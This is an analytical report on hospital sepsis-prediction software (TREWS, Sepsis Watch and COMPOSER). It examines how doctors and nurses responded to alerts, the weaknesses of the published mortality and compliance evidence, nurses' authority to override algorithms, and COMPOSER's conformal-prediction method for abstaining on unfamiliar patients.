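
| What happened | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS did not flag them | 1,772 | 18% |
| TREWS flagged them, but no doctor entered an evaluation | 430 | 4% |
| A doctor dismissed the alert | 2,215 | 23% |
| A doctor confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 55% |

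Dismissals therefore account for more of the unconfirmed septic patients than the software's misses do, and ignored alerts account for very few. Improving the accuracy of doctors' answers at these hospitals would have helped much more than persuading them to answer more alerts.

Doctors who responded within an hour dismissed 27% of septic patients' alerts, while those who took more than six hours dismissed 37%. Doctors may have responded to the easier cases first, which could explain the difference.

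### How many of those dismissals were mistakes?

Some of the 2,215 dismissals were probably right when the doctor made them. Doctors use the page to record whether the patient has sepsis now, but the researchers decided afterwards whether the patient had sepsis during the visit or stay. If a patient became septic hours after the alert, the dismissal counts as wrong even if the doctor was correct at the time.

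The retrospective diagnosis is also imperfect. The researchers used an automated method that searches the record for organ dysfunction together with signs and orders that suggest infection, and tries to discount cases that other illnesses could explain. In *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* (Henry, Hager and colleagues, 2019), physicians reviewed cases that this method identified and agreed that 79% were sepsis. If the same rate held here, about 1,600 of the 7,603 "septic" patients did not have it. In the extreme case where doctors had dismissed the alerts for all 1,600, they would have missed only about 10% of the truly septic patients, not 29%.

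That extreme is unlikely. In a stricter analysis, Henry and colleagues counted only septic patients who later received at least four days of antibiotics, or antibiotics until they died or moved to a hospice or another hospital. They also required that nobody had ordered antibiotics before the alert and that a doctor had evaluated the alert within three hours. Doctors had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these 2,463 patients, again 29%. Sustained antibiotic treatment is good evidence that doctors came to believe the patient had a serious infection, so mislabelling can't explain most of the dismissals.

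The same analysis included only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert, so for those 712 the dismissal at most delayed treatment. This criterion also excluded any septic patient who went longer without antibiotics, and those cases would be the most serious errors.

As in the studies of Epic's model, the retrospective diagnosis depends partly on clinicians' orders. If a doctor dismisses an alert and no culture or antibiotics follow, the dismissal will usually count as correct. Confirming an alert tends to lead to the orders that the method uses to identify sepsis. The true accuracy of the override could therefore be lower than the table shows.

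A more recent study avoids much of this by having physicians judge the cases. It supported the US clearance of a newer sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, the company that sells the Johns Hopkins technology. Medical Device Network describes the flag as part of the TREWS platform. According to the clearance document from the US device regulator, the FDA (2026), the study covered 7,732 visits and stays at four hospitals. The software flagged 185 of the 233 septic patients within the 24 hours around onset, a sensitivity of 79%. It also flagged 784 patients without sepsis, so about one flagged patient in five had it. The share of individual flags that were correct was lower, at 11.7%, because one patient can set off several.

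The FDA study did not measure doctors' verdicts, but if doctors judged the new flags as well as they judged the earlier alerts, a confirmation would raise a flagged patient's chance of sepsis from 19% to about 40%. More than half of confirmed patients would not have sepsis, which is a reason to keep looking for other diagnoses after a doctor clicks "confirm".

### Which septic patients doctors dismissed

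Henry and colleagues looked for factors that made doctors more or less likely to evaluate a septic patient's alert within three hours, and to dismiss it after evaluating it. The table gives risk ratios adjusted for the other factors. A ratio of 1.28 means the response was 28% more likely, and a dash means no clear difference.

| Factor | Prompt evaluation | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor works in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
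| Doctor evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Patient more severely ill than most | – | 1.46 |
| Key signs of sepsis absent | – | 1.28 |
| Many alerts in the unit in the past day | 0.94 | – |
| Evening shift (3pm to 11pm) | – | 1.20 |
| Night shift (11pm to 7am) | – | 1.19 |

"Key signs absent" means that the patient had at most one of three abnormalities: high lactate, an abnormal white blood cell count and an abnormal temperature. Doctors opened these patients' alerts as readily as other patients' but rejected them more often. This is diagnostically reasonable, because a patient without the usual signs is less likely to have sepsis. But it also means that doctors' review of the alerts was weakest for atypical cases, where a doctor working alone is most likely to need help.

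The higher dismissal rate for severely ill patients may be more dangerous, because a delay in treatment harms them most. These patients often have another serious condition that could explain their failing organs, which gives the doctor a plausible reason to reject the alert.

There was little sign of alert fatigue. When a unit had received many alerts in the past day, doctors were 6% less likely to evaluate a new one promptly, and no more likely to dismiss it. This may be because 13 alerts a day is a fairly light load for a whole hospital.

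The finding that doctors dismiss more alerts on evening and night shifts is less reliable than it looks. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy doctors may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the documentation for confirming it. But the adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above 1, at 1.12. The three shifts cover the whole day, so dismissals can't be more common in each of them than in the other two. Before adjustment, only the night shift had clearly more dismissals, with a ratio of 1.15. Doctors may well dismiss more alerts at night, but the evidence for the evening is weak.

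Experience with the tool had a much larger association with dismissals. Doctors who had evaluated another alert in the past month were 34% less likely to dismiss a septic patient's alert, and emergency doctors were 53% less likely. Practice may improve judgement, but these doctors may also confirm alerts more readily for all patients. Emergency departments in particular face pressure from the SEP-1 quality measure to treat by protocol. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it included only septic patients, so a doctor who confirmed every alert would have had a perfect record. The researchers didn't report how often the same doctors confirmed alerts for patients without sepsis, which would be needed to tell the explanations apart.

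### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

The best-known result about TREWS comes from a companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022), *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients during the study, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom the system flagged before they began antibiotics. Patients whose alert a doctor confirmed within three hours had an adjusted hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative difference of 18.7%. These figures imply adjusted mortality rates of about 14.3% and 17.6%, respectively.

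The study's comparison group included patients whose alert a doctor had read promptly and dismissed, as well as patients whose alerts nobody evaluated within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* mentions only the second kind. The study therefore compared septic patients whom doctors recognised quickly with those they did not, rather than patients treated with and without TREWS. A doctor who confirmed an alert within minutes might have recognised the sepsis just as quickly without it.

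Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected to drawing conclusions about the system from this comparison. They aren't neutral either, since they developed a rival sepsis system, but their objection is sound. The difference could arise even if the alerts had no effect. Suppose 500 septic patients have obvious signs and a 12% risk of death, while another 500 have confusing signs and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Among the 600 confirmed patients, 88 die, or 14.7%. Among the other 400, 72 die, or 18%, which is 3.3 points higher.

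Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, which would remove much of a gap like this. Their result could be entirely spurious only if differences of about this size remained after the adjustment. That is possible because the adjustment can use only what is in the record. An emergency doctor described the same limit in TREWS, telling interviewers that it "can't help you with what it can't see". The study could also understate the benefit of confirmation, if doctors dismissed alerts for patients who looked well at the bedside and those patients were in fact at lower risk.

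Staffing is another possible explanation. An overstretched team might confirm alerts late and also give worse care in general. Adams told Freethink that such environmental factors had little influence on how clinicians responded. None of the shift or workload factors changed prompt evaluation by more than 6%, which supports his claim. But his answer doesn't address differences between the patients, which are the larger concern. Doctors were 46% more likely to dismiss alerts for severely ill septic patients, who were presumably also more likely to die.

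The evidence on treatment times has a similar problem. Henry and colleagues found that when a doctor confirmed a septic patient's alert within three hours, the adjusted median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when no doctor did. But a doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will naturally order antibiotics, and one who has recorded the opposite usually won't. A fairer comparison, between alerts that doctors evaluated promptly, whatever they decided, and alerts they did not, gives a difference of 1.12 hours. This comparison doesn't group alerts by the doctor's diagnosis, though the difference may still partly reflect more attentive doctors.

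Adams and colleagues called their finding an association and said that large randomised trials should confirm it. Other descriptions of the results were less careful. Suchi Saria, who led the research, said "we're seeing lives saved" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022). In 2026 the trade magazine 24x7 reported a Johns Hopkins release crediting the system with reducing hospital deaths by nearly 20%. That would be wrong even if the whole association were causal, because the 18.7% figure applies only to flagged septic patients whose alerts doctors confirmed promptly, not to all patients in the hospitals or even all those with sepsis.

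Saria founded Bayesian Health, and both she and the university own equity in it. A licence agreement with the company also entitles them and Katharine Henry to a share of revenue. The researchers disclosed these interests, and Johns Hopkins reviewed and approved the arrangement. The interests are a good reason to want a randomised trial run by people without a stake in the result, though they don't make the counts wrong.

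### Trusting the system without understanding it

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. Most could not say how it differed from the old rule-based alert, except that it used more measurements. Some wrongly believed that it checked whether each value had crossed a fixed limit, when it combined many values and the patient's history into one estimate.

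They still used the system. They said that understanding the model's logic in an individual case would not change their decision. They had learned to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and asking its developers questions. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test it, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own.

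In Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association, attributed the high adoption of TREWS to the developers' decision to show which factors had triggered an alert. Henry and colleagues had suggested this as one possible reason. The interviews give it little support, because clinicians said they rarely had time to explore features such as the stars. No hospital used TREWS without the stars, so their effect is unknown. Experiments that vary what clinicians see are better suited to measuring it.

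Misunderstanding how the model works could still affect whether a doctor dismisses an alert. TREWS was built to combine many small changes, but a doctor who thinks it checks fixed limits may mistake an alert for a patient with nearly normal values for a malfunction. This might help explain why doctors dismissed more alerts for septic patients without the key signs, though the researchers did not test the link.

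The clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes". They said an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but would not sway them, and that they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. People are often poor judges of what influences them, so this is weak evidence against automation bias. The clinicians did worry about that bias in others. One expected many people to let a tool make their decisions instead of examining the patient, and had already seen colleagues do so. Several also feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care and push doctors to treat patients they did not believe were septic.

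The adoption study doesn't show how common over-reliance was. The nearest measure is the 5,256 confirmed alerts for patients who, according to the later review, did not have sepsis. Some of those patients may have had an infection that justified antibiotics, and the doctors might have suspected sepsis in others without any alert. Henry and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure unnecessary antibiotic prescribing and left the question to future research.

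The interviews were also biased towards satisfied users. They took place at one hospital where adoption was high, the participants had agreed to talk, and the research team included the system's developers. Doctors who had given up on the alerts would have been less likely to take part.

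## Sepsis Watch at Duke and the authority of nurses

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The system shows alerts to a rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital, who reads the patient's record and telephones the emergency doctor. The Johns Hopkins system, by contrast, alerts the treating doctor directly. Duke's nurses got doctors to listen, but they could not dismiss an alert themselves, and the results Duke has released are too weak to show whether patients did better. Nurses at other hospitals describe pressure to follow an alert or protocol against their own judgement. Much of that pressure comes from hospital rules, which a more accurate model would not change.

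### From the dashboard to the telephone

An earlier warning system at Duke sent pop-up alerts straight to frontline staff, more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the alerts. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Sepsis Watch team wanted someone else to receive the alerts and chose rapid response nurses, who have intensive care experience and already responded to deteriorating patients around the hospital. Clinicians on the team believed that most failures in sepsis care came from unfinished treatment rather than missed sepsis, so much of the software tracks treatment.

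The model is a recurrent neural network, a kind of deep learning model suited to data that arrive over time. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of meeting Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate set of fixed rules checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets those criteria. The nurse sees the results on a tablet as coloured cards.

| Card | Meaning | Nurse's original instructions |
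|---|---|---|
| Black | Patient already meets the sepsis criteria | Call the emergency doctor |
| Red | High risk (score above 60%) | Call the emergency doctor |
| Orange | Medium risk | Keep watching |
| Yellow | Low risk | Keep watching |

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that on an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven were at high risk. So the fixed rules accounted for roughly two-thirds of the patients the nurse had to call about, and the deep learning model's predictions accounted for the rest.

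The red threshold, a score of 60%, is easy to misread as a 60% chance of sepsis. Its positive predictive value was only 20%, so the score is not a calibrated probability. A doctor who heard "over 60% risk" on the telephone would have overestimated the patient's chance of sepsis at least threefold. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) explains that the designers replaced the number with colours to make the display quicker to read. This probably prevented some of that confusion, but the colour does not show the nurse how reliable the score is for a particular patient.

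Every patient's card starts on a page called Triage, with the black and red cards at the top. The nurse calls the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient in the emergency department. The nurse then moves the card to Screened if the doctor decides that the patient doesn't need treatment for sepsis, to Monitoring if the patient needs further evaluation, or to Treatment if the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment. For patients in Treatment, the nurse tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours and follows up with the bedside nurse about any that are late.

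Only the doctor could diagnose sepsis or start treatment. The nurse could move a red or black card to Screened or Treatment only after the telephone call. The first version of the software had a "snooze" function that hid a patient for 12 hours. Duke removed it in January 2019 so that every patient stayed visible.

Under the original rules, the nurse had to call about every red or black card, including those that looked wrong. The nurse therefore could not filter out false alerts, although people often describe the role that way. If the 20% figure held in live use, four in five calls about red cards concerned patients who would not develop sepsis. After Sandhu's interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This removed some pointless calls, but the nurse still relied on the doctor's judgement to decide which calls to skip.

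### Trust without explanations

The developers made little attempt to explain individual scores. They argued that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, and that nobody fully understands sepsis itself. They tried to earn trust instead by training the model on Duke's own patients, running it silently for three months and presenting individual cases, including failures, to staff. In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, styled after a drug label, they warned against using the model in intensive care and stated that it gives no reasons for high scores.

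Sendak writes that the team never used the term "artificial intelligence" in communications or presentations, and described Sepsis Watch as a tool to support staff. That may have reduced resistance, but it can't have helped people understand what they were using. Both the doctors and the nurses Sandhu interviewed said they knew too little to judge whether the model was valid.

Sandhu interviewed seven emergency doctors and eight rapid response nurses between January and April 2019. The nurses trusted the system more than the doctors did. Some nurses had seen flagged patients arrive later in their intensive care unit, and the project team sent the nurses figures on the programme's performance. The doctors got less feedback. Several asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had caught, much as clinicians at Johns Hopkins did.

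One emergency doctor complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch followed an hour later, although they had already considered infection and decided that full sepsis treatment was unnecessary. The complaint is plausible because the model's inputs, like those of Epic's first version, include orders that staff may have placed because they suspected sepsis. The developers included these orders because they improved the model's accuracy. Another doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them.

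Doctors who doubted an alert reported that they still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. One described "imagining the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting for a call. A record of the doctor's decision would therefore understate the system's influence, because a doctor who ruled out sepsis might still order extra tests.

These interviews probably make the system look better than it was, because four of the 15 participants had helped develop it and department leaders had invited the volunteers. The ethnographic research in *The Human Body is a Black Box* was broader, with 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding. It found that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted. That would be mild automation bias that faded with experience, but the researchers did not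 measure it.

### The work behind a call

The nurses soon began reading a patient's full record before calling, a step the designers had not planned. They opened the call with the patient's symptoms and the tests already under way, to show the doctor that this was not a cold call. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

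In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair" work because the nurses were mending working relationships that the new system had disrupted. They argue that hospitals often overlook and undervalue this work. Much of it was emotional labour, such as staying polite and brief with a busy doctor who did not know the nurse and had not asked for the call.

Some of this work followed from the decision to do without explanations. Doctors asked why a patient was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the Duke nurse practitioner Dina Sarro said in the magazine feature *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses instead built a clinical argument from the patient's record. Sendak and colleagues concluded that clinicians had to explain the clinical decision but not the model's output,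 and that connecting the two took significant labour. However, the nurses' argument did not explain why the model had raised the alert, and it could make a false alert sound more convincing.

The nurses ranked below the doctors, which limited how far they could act on their own conclusions. One told Sandhu that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them," because the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Deferring is sensible when the doctor has just examined the patient, but it means that a nurse who had found something worrying in the record might drop it after the doctor said no. Another nurse thought that doctors would resent a stranger urging them over the telephone to start antibiotics, and that it would be easier in person. At first, some doctors feared that if they declined to treat and the patient became septic, the nurse's call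 would expose them to a malpractice suit. That fear would have added to the pressure from SEP-1 to treat doubtful cases.

The calls could also come late. A doctor resuscitating a patient might be unreachable for an hour or two, and nurses sometimes waited for more results because they felt uncomfortable calling with little information. Among patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department before the launch, half met the criteria within 1.9 hours of arrival, so an hour's delay could use up most of the model's warning time.

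### Results at Duke

The main published result is how often staff completed the treatment steps in the federal SEP-1 measure. According to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, Will Ratliff, who managed the project, reported that staff completed all the steps for 28% of sepsis patients on average from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% in the next six months. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* likewise states that compliance with the three-hour steps doubled.

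An average that goes back to 2016 may exaggerate the change if care was already improving. Sendak gives a more recent baseline, though for a shorter list of steps. Between March and August 2018, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours.

A real improvement also wouldn't show that the predictions were useful, because Sepsis Watch assigned a nurse to follow up on unfinished treatment. That alone could raise compliance, even for patients whose sepsis was obvious. University of California San Diego researchers found the evidence that compliance itself saves lives to be limited.

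HIMSS, a health technology association, credits Sepsis Watch with a 31% fall in Duke's sepsis mortality, but gives no study design, dates or comparison group. It presents the result as a success for its own programme for rating hospitals' record systems. Its figures for Duke's previous alerts also seem inconsistent. It reports about 5.5 false alerts for each correct one, which would mean that about 15% of alerts were correct, but also says that only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis.

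Duke registered a clinical trial, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, with mortality as a secondary outcome. The record lists 32,003 patients in a single group, so they can only be compared with earlier patients. Sendak explains that the team considered randomising patients but feared that the trained nurses would apply their new habits to patients in the comparison group. Randomising whole hospitals would have avoided this, and Sendak suggested it as a later step. None of these results is adequate evidence that Sepsis Watch saves lives.

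In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits at four emergency sites run by Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, but the positive predictive value, roughly averaged over all possible thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25. The model ranks patients well, but most of its alerts would be false, so somebody would still have to separate the true alerts from the false ones.

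### When a nurse refuses

Nurses at Duke had to call a doctor after an alert, but they did not have to treat the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described a different arrangement in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. His hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis after she arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, and he feared it would end up in her lungs.

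The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

The alert may well have been right. A dialysis patient with very low blood pressure could easily have had sepsis, and Hart was objecting to the fluids, not the diagnosis. If she did have sepsis, a perfect model would also have flagged her and led to the same order. The danger came from a protocol that attached one treatment to every flag, and from a charge nurse who treated the flag as final. A doctor who happened to be within earshot protected the woman. A rule letting any nurse withhold the fluids until a doctor had seen the patient would have made that protection dependable without changing the software.

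Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, objected to a milder obligation. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert from Kaiser's central monitoring team, which sends alerts of all kinds, and he estimated that about half are false. That would be a low share of false alerts for a sepsis system, and staff often can't tell that an alert is false until they check the patient. But each check takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who still make the decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a nurse may be free to reject an alert after assessing the patient but not to skip the assessment.

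Survey results suggest that some nurses cannot override an algorithm when they disagree with it. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' interests. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor and 31% could not override it at all, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The last group is about 7% of everyone surveyed.

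In National Nurses United's 2024 survey of 2,300 members, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used an algorithm to predict patient outcomes said they could not override its prediction (Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*). Some outlets, including Healthcare Brew, give 29% as the share who cannot override AI in general, but Fierce Healthcare ties that figure to automated entries about wounds and pain.

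The union surveyed its own members while campaigning against these tools, and neither survey was specifically about sepsis alerts. "Cannot override" is also ambiguous. A nurse who can't change a risk score on the screen may still be free to ignore it, and one who can dismiss an alert may face discipline for not following the protocol. The surveys show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how often a sepsis alert has forced a nurse to give treatment.

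### What nurses' organisations want

National Nurses United demands a right to override AI within a nurse's scope of practice "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The protection from punishment matters most, because hospitals already say that clinicians have the final word. The union's executive director, Bonnie Castillo, told the US Senate that hospitals were using AI to replace registered nurses with cheaper staff who follow instructions from algorithms. Those staff might lack the training to spot what Hart did.

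The professional bodies are less hostile to the technology. The American Academy of Nursing supports AI that assists nurses' judgement without replacing it. The American Nurses Association convened nursing leaders in April 2026, and their report listed automation bias as a main risk. It also described nurses as the final accountable decision-makers (Pennic, 2026, *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*). That principle is hard to apply to sepsis. A nurse can be accountable for giving fluids that will obviously harm a patient, but at Duke doctors made the decisions about diagnosis and treatment, so it would be unfair to hold nurses responsible for cases they had no power to close.

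Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the association's parent organisation, was enthusiastic about sepsis prediction in the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). He said a model could connect a slowly rising heart rate with a past infection that the patient forgot to mention. But he worried that companies develop tools without involving nurses and then hand them over as extra work.

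Some nurses have tried to get a say through their union contracts. At UC Davis Health in California, the contract let nurse Melissa Beebe ask for a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a wearable vital-signs monitor in 2023. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Kaiser nurses carried a banner reading "Trust Nurses Not A.I." at a protest outside a hospital leaders' conference in Denver in July 2026.

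### Is a dedicated nurse worth it?

Duke's arrangement was probably an improvement on pop-ups for doctors. The doctors Sandhu interviewed said they often ignored automated alerts but paid attention to a person. The person calling had also read the record and would follow up on treatment. But one doctor described every call as "completely disruptive", especially when it contained nothing new. Doctors then had to pass the message on to the trainee doctor and bedside nurse.

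Sendak estimates that building and introducing Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees. Duke also created a full-time post to help staff adopt it. If each review and call took 15 minutes, a nurse handling 21 patients a day would spend more than five hours on them, on top of other duties. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that hospitals increase the risk of burnout when they add such tools without redesigning the work around them. Some of Duke's nurses enjoyed the new role, but a hospital short of bedside nurses would find it harder to spare one.

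Duke could reduce the calls by letting nurses close alerts that look false. Over ten days, it would have about 70 red cards, 14 of them for patients who would develop sepsis. If the nurses were as accurate as the Johns Hopkins doctors, who confirmed 71% of alerts for septic patients and dismissed 75% of the rest, they would make about 24 calls instead of 70, but they would not call about four of those 14 patients. Nurses working from a screen might well do worse than doctors who can examine the patient. Calling about every red card is tedious, but it avoids missing these patients.

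The trial record describes a plan to let rapid response nurses order treatment under an agreed protocol for patients judged suitable. This would save time when the doctor is busy with an emergency, but it would also weaken the doctor's independent check, and the nurse placing the order might be looking only at a screen. The safety of a dialysis patient like Hart's would then depend on the dialysis being obvious in the record, or on a bedside nurse having the authority to stop the fluids.

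## Systems that report their own uncertainty: COMPOSER and SepsisLab

Clinicians who get an alert from the Epic model, TREWS or Sepsis Watch cannot see how reliable the score is for a particular patient. COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, gives no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from the records it was trained on. SepsisLab, from a team at Ohio State, Northeastern and other institutions, always gives a prediction, but shows a range around it and lists the tests that would narrow the range. COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments in 2022, and fewer patients with sepsis died than expected, though the study can't show how much the software contributed. The evidence for SepsisLab is much weaker, and consists mainly of the opinions of six clinicians who tried a prototype.

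### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER stands for Conformal Multidimensional Prediction of Sepsis Risk. Its developers include researchers who criticised the Johns Hopkins mortality study. Every hour, the software collects up to 34 vital signs and laboratory results for each patient, along with six background facts such as age. It gives old measurements less weight by pulling them towards the average. At the initial setting, a 24-hour-old lactate result keeps 54% of its distance from the average. The software learns a separate rate for each measurement during training. A small neural network then condenses the measurements into 40 numbers that summarise the patient's state at that hour.

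Before calculating a risk, the software checks whether this summary resembles past cases. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for testing whether a new case belongs with a set of old ones. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the procedure:

1. The developers store two sets of summaries, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
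2. The software compares the new summary with every summary in a set. The less similar they are overall, the higher the new patient's score for being unusual. It scores each stored case in the same way.
3. It counts the stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new patient. Their share of the set is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is 0.05 or lower for both sets, the software marks the patient as "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. If the patient fits either set, it calculates a risk score.

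Suppose a set holds 99 stored cases, and three of them are at least as unusual as the new patient. The standard formula counts the new patient too, so p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. This is below 0.05, so the patient does not fit the set, and the software abstains if the patient does not fit the other set either. With seven such cases instead of three, p would be 0.08 and the software would give a prediction. (COMPOSER's own formula leaves out the added ones and gives 3/99, or 0.03, but the difference disappears in a large set.)

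If a new patient belongs to the same population as the 99 stored cases, the patient is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by how unusual they are. A cutoff of 0.05 rejects patients who rank among the five most unusual, so the test wrongly rejects about 5% of familiar patients. This holds only if the stored cases are a fair sample, and COMPOSER's are not, because its developers selected them partly for having few gaps in their data and accurate predictions. That probably helps explain why COMPOSER abstains much more than 5% of the time, even at the hospital where it was developed.

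The p-value measures only how closely a patient resembles past cases. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean a 4% chance of sepsis, and a high p-value does not mean that the risk score is right, because a patient who closely resembles past cases can still be hard to diagnose. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, a 2024 study of patients who already had sepsis, used conformal prediction for such ambiguous cases. Its model flagged a patient for clinician review when its prediction did not clearly favor survival or death.

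### What abstention removed

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units at UC San Diego and Emory University. Across more than six million hourly assessments, it marked as indeterminate about 20% of the hours from patients without sepsis and about 8% of the hours leading up to sepsis. The gap is partly deliberate, because the developers chose the stored cases to avoid marking septic patients as indeterminate.

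These are shares of hours, not of patients. A patient can be indeterminate one hour and have a score the next, once blood results arrive. Typically, only about 1.1% of septic patients were indeterminate in every relevant hour. Ordinary misses were more common, with roughly 4–10% of septic patients never getting a correct alert.

The table shows the fall in false alarms, converted to a daily number for a full 20-bed unit. The plain neural network is a simpler model that uses the same number of inputs and never abstains.

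| Unit | Compared with | False alarms from the other model | False alarms from COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emory intensive care | Plain neural network | 142 | 21 |
| Emory emergency department | Plain neural network | 83 | 18 |
| San Diego intensive care | Epic's first version | 63 | 14 |
| San Diego emergency department | Epic's first version | 24 | 23 |

The reductions at Emory, of 85% and 78%, are the study's main result. They can't be attributed to abstention alone, because COMPOSER also treats old measurements differently from the plain network. A fairer test would have compared COMPOSER with a copy that never abstained.

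The figures for Emory's intensive care unit are also inconsistent. The plain network raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours, and only about 3% of all hours led up to sepsis. Even if it had flagged all of that 3%, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would have been right, yet the study reports a positive predictive value of 23%. The researchers may have counted alarms differently for the two measures.

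The comparison with Epic's model matters most in the emergency department, because San Diego later used COMPOSER there. The two models raised almost the same number of false alarms in that department, and Epic's alerts had the higher positive predictive value, 36% against 21%. But COMPOSER's alerts came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

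Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score, but their data suggest that the difference is important. Judging from the published shares, between 1% and 2% of the indeterminate hours in Emory's emergency department led up to sepsis, compared with about 0.4% of the hours with a score below the threshold. Most indeterminate patients do not have sepsis, but a nurse who takes "indeterminate" to mean "low risk" would still underestimate the danger severalfold.

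### Live use in San Diego

UC San Diego began using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the previous 23. The study included 6,217 patients with sepsis, 1,152 of them treated after COMPOSER was switched on.

The alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, and it lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer "No infection suspected", which mutes further alerts for 8 hours. The other answers, "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress" and "Will notify MD immediately", mute them for 12 hours. A nurse who wants to notify the doctor can send a message from the same window. Nurses at San Diego can therefore dismiss an alert on their own authority, which nurses at Duke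 could not do.

Boussina and colleagues describe no message for patients marked as indeterminate. A nurse who opens such a patient's chart sees no alert, just as for a patient with a low score.

The workload was light, at about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering, and these shares stayed steady over the five months. Alert volume was low partly because the system's rules block alerts once sepsis treatment has begun. The low volume makes the response rate hard to compare with that of a hospital whose nurses see several alerts a shift.

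After COMPOSER was introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Using a statistical model of earlier trends, the researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without it (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points is a relative fall of 17%, or 22 more survivors than expected. Staff also completed all the recommended treatment steps for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

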